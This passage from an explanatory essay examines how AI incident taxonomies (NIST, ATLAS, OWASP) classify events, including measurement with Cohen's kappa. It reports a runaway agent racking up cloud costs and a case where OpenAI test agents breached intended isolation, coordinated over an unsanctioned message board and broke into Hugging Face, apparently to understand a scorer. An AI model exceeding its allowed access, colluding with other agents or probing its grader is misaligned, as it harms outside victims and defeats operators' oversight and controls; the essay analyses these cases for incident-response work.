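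Two earlier interview studies support the premise that practitioners lacked such a vocabulary. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their learning systems. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with other security threats. Both studies predate the NIST reports, and neither compared people who had a taxonomy with people who did not, so they identify a need but do not show that the categories meet it.

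More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the topics they discussed still included consistent terminology for classifying incidents, more than a year after NIST's second edition.

A direct test would give the same incidents to two analysts and compare their labels. Raw agreement is misleading when one class is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

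$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which the analysts agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each analyst labels 80 of 100 incidents "prompt injection" and 20 "other", and they agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ of them, so kappa is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38, which is not impressive. Such a test should compare techniques and objectives separately. Two analysts who both recognise model poisoning could still choose different NIST identifiers because they disagree about the attacker's purpose.

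Counting incidents by class would also help a company decide what to defend against, but the number of cases in ATLAS doesn't measure how common attacks are. The number rose from 33 in September 2025 to 57 in May 2026, and Cunningham and Dotter report that their project with industry supplied more than 20 cases. Contributors choose which cases to submit, and some cases, such as Microsoft's 2020 exercise, are tests. The list of techniques also grew from 66 to about 101 over the same eight months, so an analyst who labelled a case in 2025 may not have had the technique that fits it best today.

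### Harm without an attacker

All of NIST's classes assume an adversary, and its 2025 report excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use". This scope is reasonable for a study of attacks, but it leaves out some of the harm that AI systems cause.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. In under an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software and disrupted live business transactions. If an attacker had caused the loop on purpose, it would have been close to NIST's energy-latency attack. With no attacker, the event doesn't fit NIST's scheme or ATLAS, although it fits OWASP's "unbounded consumption".

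In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, and no outsider had poisoned the model or injected instructions.

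METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

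In the 2006 scheme's terms, the learners at Hugging Face were the intruders. NIST's 2025 scheme has no class for the break-in, since nobody attacked OpenAI's model. ATT&CK can describe how the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, because the steps of a break-in are much the same whether a person or a program takes them. The "rogue agents" entry in OWASP's agent list also fits. The 2019 list has the closest description of the cause, since agents that attack a company to learn about a scorer resemble its reward hacking entry. That entry is under unintentional failures, even though hundreds of agents coordinated the break-in, because "unintentional" there means only that no adversary subverted the system.

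US agencies have since defined a category for such events. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their definition of an "SI control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies contrast this, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where the system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The Hugging Face case appears to have been a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face.

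The word "uninstructed" separates the new category from the ones that attack taxonomies cover. The agencies treat an action as instructed if a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor caused it. The email assistant's sending of customer records would therefore not be a control incident, because the attacker's backdoor directed it, but it could be one if there had been no backdoor or injection.

Investigators may find that distinction hard to draw. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that incidents are difficult to reproduce because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. A company that can't repeat the behaviour may never learn whether a hidden trigger caused it. NIST may still build a similar division into its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on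 cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions.

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. A victim that finds an intruder on its network usually can't tell whether a person is directing the intrusion. OpenAI traced the July break-in to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and until then any label based on the cause would have been a guess.
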